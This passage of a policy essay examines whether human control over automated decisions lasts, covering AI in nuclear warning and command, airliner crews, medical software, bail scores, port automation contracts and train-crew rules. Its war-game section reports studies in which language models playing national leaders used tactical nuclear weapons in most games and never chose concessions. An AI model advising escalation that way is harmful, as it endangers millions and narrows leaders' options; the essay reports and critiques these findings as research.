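Even willing states would struggle to inspect one another. An inspector can see that a launch console has two keys too far apart for one person to turn both. But a government can replace its target-ranking software the day after an inspection, and it would be reluctant to reveal the software at all because an enemy could study it for weaknesses. In the two-player model, a penalty has no deterrent effect when the chance of detection is zero.

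Secrecy can also make a state fear automation that does not exist. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. The state could then speed up its own system even though its rival had changed nothing.

### Where AI is entering the chain

American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways AI could do more:

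- In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile.
- The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.
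- Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

The last idea might have helped in 1983, if the software had recognised reflected sunlight.

AI could also help prepare the options. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi imagines software that shows a President which targets other weapons have already destroyed, or which matter less for the political aim. People would find it hard to keep track of this during a nuclear war. He also describes a possible future where a President approves a single plan and autonomous weapons already in the region carry out its separate strikes. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems that work this way, but the example shows how a leader could still give the order while machines took over much of the execution.

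Sources differ on how far this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and had more recent developments to draw on, but he gives no details of a deployed system. Part of the disagreement may be about which systems count as nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them.

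### The case for using it

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. McGuire goes further and thinks AI has to be present throughout nuclear command, because it will greatly improve warning and detection, but he wants only the President to decide whether to use the weapons.

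If AI saved five minutes in the earlier example, cutting warning and assessment from 8 minutes to 3, the President would have 17 minutes to decide instead of 12. This is the best argument for AI in the chain, since its speed would protect human judgement. The argument holds only if the military gives the saved minutes to the President and doesn't use them to plan for a faster launch.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues for using AI to predict how an enemy would react. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In his example, planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and a model estimates China's likely response:

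| Response | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters thinks it would be irresponsible not to use a model that predicted enemy reactions better than people could.

Nobody can check the model's calibration, because there is no record of an attack on a Chinese naval base to compare with its estimates. The figures add up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer that to 3 or 30 per cent. Human advisers' estimates have the same problem, but advisers are less likely to give a precise number that hides the uncertainty.

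### The case that it empties the promise

Shanahan worries most about AI outside the formal nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on troop movements, and that summary might shape an assessment that reaches the President. Nobody in the room would know that AI had contributed, so nobody would question it. Errors could also spread if several systems relied on one another's output. Shanahan proposes that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

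Kimball worries that software will give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves no room for a creative way out. Automation bias would make leaders less likely to look beyond the menu. If the software prepares three strike options and leaves out a phone call to the enemy's leader, the President still has full authority to decide but may never consider calling.

Agahi, linking to work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that AI assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important information or uncertainty. AI may be good at detecting a launch, but judging whether it is a genuine threat takes political and military context, which Petrov's judgement depended on.

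None of these critics wants to ban AI from everything nuclear. Shanahan, whom Peters quotes at length, expects it to be useful in warhead safety, for example. The critics and supporters disagree about whether a promise to have a human make the final decision offers much protection once AI shapes the earlier steps. The critics are right about the wording, because several of the promises don't mention those steps.

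It is less certain how much AI would influence the decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets identifying aircraft seldom changed their answer to match a wrong AI recommendation. Presidents may resist such advice more firmly than the cadets did, or they may have too little time to resist it.

### What the war games measured

Both sides have cited *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study in which AI models played the leaders of two invented superpowers in simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total.

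On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one and telling only that player.

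At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

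GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. This matters for nuclear command, where time is often short. But Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain some of the difference.

The 95 per cent figure is easy to misread as the chance that a model will recommend a nuclear strike. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If they had chosen nuclear use independently 9 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

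1 − 0.91^31 ≈ 95 per cent.

The real choices weren't independent, because one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon choice can appear in nearly every game.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models for single recommendations on 76 crisis scenarios, which came in many versions and named real countries. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often, a version of Gemini, did so 1.9 per cent of the time.

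The models were also inconsistent. Each answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. A President advised to threaten nuclear war might have received a different recommendation if an aide had run the program again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Neither study shows that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because neither tested people on the same exercise. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with invented states and conditions for winning. Some prompts presented the opportunity as one that might not come again, which encourages aggression. The models are also older than the best ones available by late 2026.

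The studies show that a model's advice can change sharply with a deadline, with the country named, or from one run to the next. That is a good reason not to let such a model choose the options a leader sees. It gives less support to the claim that governments are in danger of letting a model launch nuclear weapons, since no government has proposed doing so.

### Why the line has held

As far as outsiders can tell, no state lets a machine order a nuclear attack without a person. Based on rivalry alone, we would expect some state to have done so, because, as Vaddi points out, computers could have carried out a prepared war plan decades ago. Three explanations are plausible.

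**Secure second-strike forces** let a state retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to react within minutes. Missile submarines provide most of this security because they are hard to find. In the two-player model, such forces reduce what a state gains by removing the human from the launch decision. Perimeter supports this explanation, because Soviet leaders automated most where they feared that an attack would prevent them from retaliating.

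AI could weaken this protection without entering nuclear command, by making submarines easier to find. Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine at sea. If those chances were independent, it would sink all four submarines in a group of four once in 10,000 attempts. Britain and France may each have only one at sea, which the enemy would sink once in ten attempts. A breakthrough in detection would also expose every submarine in a fleet at once, so larger fleets would lose much of their advantage.

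The two former officials disagree about how soon that could happen. Vaddi doesn't think it is close. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and would not count on submarines staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. If he is right, the pressure to launch on warning will grow, and so will the case for automating the response.

**Leaders' wish to keep power**
A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the greatest power of the office. Vaddi adds that leaders badly want to avoid using nuclear weapons and see the choice as political, so a calculation of targets destroyed will not settle it. Soviet leaders kept the power to activate Perimeter, which is consistent with a wish to keep control of the decision.

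But leaders have given away launch authority when they feared that an attack would cut them off. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave senior American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. Perimeter's duty officers would have received authority in a similar way. In both cases leaders were willing to give up the decision, but they gave it to people rather than machines. The wish to keep power therefore can't fully explain why the decision to launch has stayed with people.

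No state can test an automatic launch system in a real nuclear attack, whereas an airline can test new equipment with two pilots aboard. A single mistaken launch could kill millions. Showing that a system would launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without a mistaken launch, by the same arithmetic as for airliners. Engineers could analyse the components instead, as they do for aircraft, but they could not list everything an enemy might do to deceive the system.

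This explanation accounts for military officers' caution better than for the rule itself. Nobody has tested human command in a nuclear attack either. A leader who feared losing every weapon might accept an unproven machine, since no regulator can require proof that it works.

The first explanation seems the strongest, because it also explains why the Soviet Union automated more than the United States did. But it rests on a comparison of two countries that differed in many other ways, including how much their leaders trusted their officers. The lack of a trial helps explain why even Perimeter kept people at the end of the chain. The boundary has not faced a large nuclear attack, so we can infer little from its survival so far about what would happen in one.

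### What would settle it

Better submarine detection would provide the clearest test of why states have kept launch decisions in human hands. If states whose submarines had become easy to find began to automate their response, while states with safer forces did not, secure forces would be the main reason. If the exposed states instead gave human commanders advance authority to launch, distrust of machines would matter more. They might also build more submarines or spread their missiles out, which would relieve the pressure without changing launch authority.

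Testing whether the lack of a trial matters would take longer. A military could run warning software alongside its officers for years without letting it affect their reports, then compare how each had handled false alarms and missile tests. If the software did better throughout and the state still kept the officers, a lack of evidence would not be the reason it kept them. The comparison would cover only warning and assessment, because detecting missiles, even perfectly, does not settle whether a leader should retaliate.

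Governments could find out much sooner how AI affects decisions. They could run the same crisis exercise with many teams of senior officials, giving half the teams options written by staff and the other half options written by AI, and record how often each group chose to use nuclear weapons, asked for an option it hadn't been given, or noticed an error planted in the assessment. If the teams given AI options rarely asked for others, Kimball's worry would have solid support. Governments could publish those three figures without revealing their war plans.

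Whether states are keeping their promises is the hardest thing to establish. Kimball proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. In the reports, governments would at least have to say which steps they think a human must perform, and outsiders could compare the answers. Without such reports, the public may learn what happened years later from people who worked on the system, as it did with Perimeter.

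## Which institutional features go with stable boundaries

The carve-out for nuclear launch seems to have held without inspectors or agreed definitions. Medicine has regulators at several levels, and they have begun to let software finish cases on its own. The amount of regulation is therefore a poor guide to whether a carve-out lasts, and comparing specific features of the institutions behind it is more useful.

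Seven features could plausibly make a carve-out more stable. If outsiders can check compliance, they can punish a breach. Someone who can veto automation and would lose from it has a reason to block it. If those who want change must prove their case, the human stays when evidence is lacking. If one body grants all exceptions, a company that it refuses cannot try another. A rule that covers what the machine feeds into a decision, as well as the final act, makes it harder for the machine to take over gradually. If keeping the human costs little, or costs every rival the same, nobody gains much by automating first. And if nobody can separate easy cases from hard ones, there is no obvious first exception.

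| Feature | Airliners | Medicine | Courts | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can check compliance | Yes. Anyone can count the pilots. | No. A signature doesn't prove that a doctor looked. | No. A judge who followed a score can still list other reasons. | No. Governments keep launch procedures secret. |
| A veto holder loses if the boundary goes | No. Pilots would lose, but regulators hold the veto. | No. Utah's medical board could only advise. | Yes. A state's top court can refuse to take work from judges. | Yes. A leader would give up the greatest power of the office. |
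| The burden of proof lies on those who want change | Yes. Europe wanted evidence that one pilot is as safe as two. | Yes. Makers normally need evidence before they can sell. | No. A legislature can require a score without a trial. | No. Nobody can demand proof from a government. |
| One body grants exceptions | Yes. A European airline has no second regulator to ask. | No. Federal and state bodies can each grant some. | Yes. Kentucky's Supreme Court authorised release by staff. | No. Each nuclear state sets its own limits. |
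| The rule covers the machine's inputs | Yes. Regulators approve the equipment as well as the crew. | No. Some decision-support software escapes federal review. | No. A judge may consider a score with a secret formula. | No. Several promises cover only the decision. |
| The human costs little, or costs all rivals alike | Yes. The two-pilot rule binds every airline. | No. A waiver can spare one company a cost its rivals bear. | Yes. Courts have no rivals. | Yes, while enough weapons would survive a first strike. |
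| Nobody can split cases into easy and hard | Yes. Any flight can turn into an emergency. | No. Software can rank scans by suspicion. | No. A score and a charge can sort arrests. | Yes. There are no routine launch orders. |
| **Result so far** | Held | New exceptions, hardly used yet | Staff release some defendants; judges decide the rest | Held, as far as outsiders know |

Airliners have six of the features, courts and nuclear launch have three each, and medicine has one. The count is at best a rough guide to stability, because courts and nuclear launch have the same count but their boundaries have fared differently. Only the row on easy and hard cases matches the results in all four domains.

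That match depends on a debatable entry. Airbus and Dassault wanted to split each flight into an easy cruise and a harder beginning and end. If that counts as a workable split, the airliners' "yes" becomes a "no" and no row matches. Two other entries are also close calls. Utah let Doctronic start renewing prescriptions with little evidence, and the broadest nuclear promises cover some of the steps before the order.

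The row on checking has a different problem, because outsiders who cannot check compliance also cannot tell whether the boundary has held. A secret breach of the nuclear boundary would look like stability to them, so the nuclear case is weak evidence that a boundary can hold without inspection.

### Pairs within one domain

Aviation and nuclear command differ in many ways besides the seven features, so comparing them makes it hard to tell which differences matter. Two boundaries in the same domain share most of their institutions, so it is easier to see why one held better than the other.

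The flight engineer and the second pilot worked in the same cockpits for the same airlines. The engineer's post disappeared and the second pilot's has lasted, even though the engineer had the stronger defender, a union that could write the post into its contracts. The burden of proof fits this outcome better than union protection does, since it has protected only the second pilot. But the capability of the equipment also fits better, because equipment could do most of the engineer's job and nobody has shown that it can do the second pilot's.

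In both disputes, regulators had already allowed smaller crews on smaller aircraft. The safety record of those flights weakened the case for keeping the flight engineer but strengthened the case for keeping the second pilot. Exempting easy cases therefore tests whether a carve-out is needed, and a bad result can strengthen it.

In Kentucky, court staff may release some defendants based on their risk score and charge, but only a judge may keep someone in jail. None of the seven features explains this difference. The same court supervises both decisions, and the same score could just as easily be used to select the riskiest defendants for automatic detention.

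Mammogram screening has the same asymmetry. Vara's software is allowed to close a case when it classifies a scan as normal with high confidence, but not when it detects cancer with equal confidence. Obvious tumours are easy cases too, so regulators cannot be deciding on ease alone.

Broad nuclear promises differ from narrow ones only in also covering the steps before the order. Comparing the two suggests that broad wording is harder to keep, because a promise that restricts more gives officials more reasons to trim it. The 2026 American report dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", while the promise about the decision itself has stayed. The comparison cannot show that broad wording works better, since outsiders cannot see whether practice differs and the United States has endorsed both kinds.

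### Machines first decide that nothing need be done

In both Kentucky and breast screening, the formula or machine may decide without a human only when the decision is not to intervene. Utah's prescription pilot has a similar limit, because the software can continue a treatment but not start or change one.

Garmin's emergency system is an exception to this pattern. It takes over the whole aircraft because, in the emergency it was built for, everyone aboard would die if nothing were done.

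Part of the explanation is probably that people will object and want to speak to a human if a machine sends them to jail or tells them they have cancer, but have no reason to if it releases them or declares them healthy. The arrangement also lets the profession keep the decisions it values most, so a medical association can still say that only doctors diagnose cancer.

But leaving someone alone can do as much harm as acting. A woman with a missed tumour loses months of treatment, and a released defendant may hurt someone.

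Mistakes of this kind can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 6 have cancer. The software flags 400 scans, including 5 of the cancers, and clears the other 600, including the sixth. Radiologists examine only the flagged scans and find all 5 cancers. In the clinic's records, the software has flagged 100 per cent of known cancers, but it has actually flagged 83 per cent of all cancers. If the clinic used these records to justify clearing more scans, it would be relying on a figure that leaves out the cancers the software missed.

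Letting a machine decide to release defendants before trial is safer in one respect, because a court soon learns who failed to appear. The case for letting a machine decide that no action is needed is therefore strongest where mistakes come to light quickly, or where people keep checking a random sample of the cases it closes.

The pattern may also apply to nuclear warning. Software that discards a faint signal as noise determines that no person will review it. This is probably less dangerous than software that raises alarms, since a false alarm could start a war, but a wrongly discarded signal could use up the few minutes a leader has to decide.

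### The dockworkers' contract

Two American carve-outs outside the four domains offer a rough check on the table.

| Feature | Port contract | Train-crew rule |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can check compliance | Yes. A jointly chosen auditor can examine new technology. | Yes. Anyone can count the crew. |
| A veto holder loses if the boundary goes | Yes, for full automation. The union would have to agree. | No. Unions can lobby and sue, but a federal agency decides. |
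| The burden of proof lies on those who want change | Yes. Employers must set out a technology's effects before buying it. | Yes, for large railroads. They must show that one person is as safe as two. |
| One body grants exceptions | No. Each port or terminal negotiates its own terms. | Yes. The same agency handles them all. |
| The rule covers the machine's inputs | Yes. It covers software as well as cranes. | Yes. The agency also regulates brakes and safety equipment. |
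| The human costs little, or costs all rivals alike | Yes, among employers from Maine to Texas. | Yes, among large railroads. |
| Nobody can split cases into easy and hard | No. Stacking in the yard is separate from loading the ship. | No. Cargo and railroad size separate the trains. |

Both carve-outs have five of the seven features, and in both, someone can separate out the easy cases. The table therefore suggests that the core of each should hold while exceptions for the easier cases grow.

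The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. In February 2025, nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the resulting contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and port employers (Fortune, 2025). USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030. It bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction", as well as remote control of the cranes that load and unload ships. The previous contract also banned full automation, according to IHS Markit.

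For most other technology, an employer must notify the union and negotiate staffing locally within 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee fails too, an arbitrator makes a final decision. The union can therefore veto full automation but can only delay partial automation and influence its terms.

Partial automation is spreading in the container yard. Rail-mounted cranes there travel part of the way on their own, and a worker watching a video feed lifts and places the container. One worker can serve several cranes, as Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains. The new contract limits this saving by requiring at least one operator for each newly installed crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Older cranes keep their existing staffing.

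Employers deny that such cranes cost jobs. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes an unnamed terminal that nearly doubled both its volume and its workers' hours while using them. If that is accurate, the hours grew because the terminal's volume did, and a port that was not growing might have cut jobs.

The contract's penalty deters only small violations. An employer that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day. At the top basic wage of $54 an hour, staffing one crane for two eight-hour shifts costs $864 a day, so a terminal that broke the rules to cut 20 such posts would save about $17,000 a day, more than the penalty. The union's right to stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation is a stronger deterrent.

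A carve-out can be strict and easy to check and still fail to bind whoever buys the machines, a gap that none of the seven features covers. In Norfolk, Virginia, the longshore union sued the state's port authority, alleging that its operating company had installed automated yard cranes without consulting the union. The authority replied that the contract did not bind it, because the operating company is the employer. A federal judge dismissed the case in early 2026 without deciding whether anyone had broken the contract, and the union may file again, according to Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. Modernisation has continued, as Progressive Railroading's *Virginia port reaches terminal modernization milestone* (2026) reported in November.

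The prediction has been right so far. No fully automated terminal is known to have opened on the East or Gulf Coast, and partly automated cranes are spreading port by port. But the contract is less than two years old and expires in 2030. The union will then have to win the same terms again, whereas a regulation stays in force until somebody changes it.

The union's president, Harold Daggett, relies on productivity as well as the contract. In ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026), he urges members to move more containers per hour so that employers have no reason to automate. "We must show the shippers that we can do what machines cannot," he told delegates. This fits the view that performance and cost decide how long a boundary lasts. Veto holders can also sell their consent. Since 1960, shippers have paid dockworkers a royalty on container cargo to compensate for work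 lost to containers.

On the West Coast, a different union's agreement allows fully automated cranes, but pressure from the union has slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach "to a snail's pace", according to the Journal of Commerce (2026). In practice, a terminal that wants to automate needs the union's support when it goes to the port commission. Informal influence over a public body can apparently slow automation even where the contract permits it.

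### Two people on a train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, with no federal minimum. A Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule that took effect in June 2024 requires at least two people on most trains. The FRA exempts certain operations that "do not pose significant safety risks".

The exceptions depend on the railroad's size and cargo. A small or mid-sized railroad that carries no hazardous materials can start running trains with one person after notifying the agency and adopting certain safety rules. One of these requires an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm if the driver stops responding and eventually brakes the train. A large railroad, or one that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two, and wait for approval.

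The history of the FRA's train crew rule is the clearest evidence on the burden of proof in any of these cases. After a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Quebec in 2013, the FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reports that one reason was that the agency had moved from a proposed minimum of two to a maximum of one without adequately explaining the change.

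In 2019 the lack of statistics showing that one-person crews were more dangerous had counted against a two-person rule. The agency still had no such statistics in 2024, but it required two people. Six railroads and two industry groups sued. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, decided on 11 August 2026, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority held that the agency could act before it had such data, since waiting for statistical certainty would mean waiting for crashes.

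Other things had changed besides the burden of proof. The agency pointed to longer trains, failures in new automatic train-control equipment and a rise of more than 40 per cent in the rate of human-error accidents between 2013 and 2022. Reuters also mentions pressure from unions and the scrutiny that followed a toxic derailment in Ohio in 2023. The accident figures only weakly support the rule, because most trains in those years already had two people aboard. The dissenting judge objected that the agency had not linked such accidents to crew size. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* likewise argues that no substantial data show a need for two people.

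The train rule also raises doubts about one of the seven features, having a single body in charge. This stops railroads from shopping around for an exception, but it also allowed one agency to abandon the whole proposal in 2019. The party in power doesn't predict what the agency will do, either. The agency withdrew the proposal under the first Trump administration, but BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, credits the second with defending the 2024 rule in court.

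The features predicted where the exceptions would fall, but this is weak confirmation because the agency wrote those exceptions into the rule from the start. A better test will be how many large railroads win approval for one-person crews, and on what evidence.

### How little four domains can show

Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. The four domains cover at most four of these combinations, and the ports and trains add at most two more. That is too few to tell which features matter, or whether some matter only in combination.

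A match between one feature and the results is also likely to arise by chance. If someone filled in the main table by tossing coins, any given row would match the four results one time in 16. The chance that at least one of the seven rows would match is

1 − (15/16)^7 ≈ 36 per cent.

The real table is worse than coin tosses in one way, because the results were known before anyone chose the features or judged the entries. A more convincing test would have independent raters score a few dozen carve-outs now, then compare those scores with outcomes in 2030, when the port contract ends.

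Failures in all four domains, and on trains, can cause grave harm. High stakes may themselves keep people in these roles by making regulators cautious and the public attentive. Because the comparison includes no low-stakes cases, it cannot separate that effect from the effect of the seven features. The choice of domains also favours carve-outs that lasted, since those that vanished soon after a machine arrived leave less to study.

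The nuclear column is the least secure. Nuclear powers have fought limited conflicts with each other, but never a war in which one of them expected to lose its arsenal within minutes. Keeping a human in the launch decision has had few disadvantages for them so far, but that entry would change in such a war, which is when the boundary matters most.
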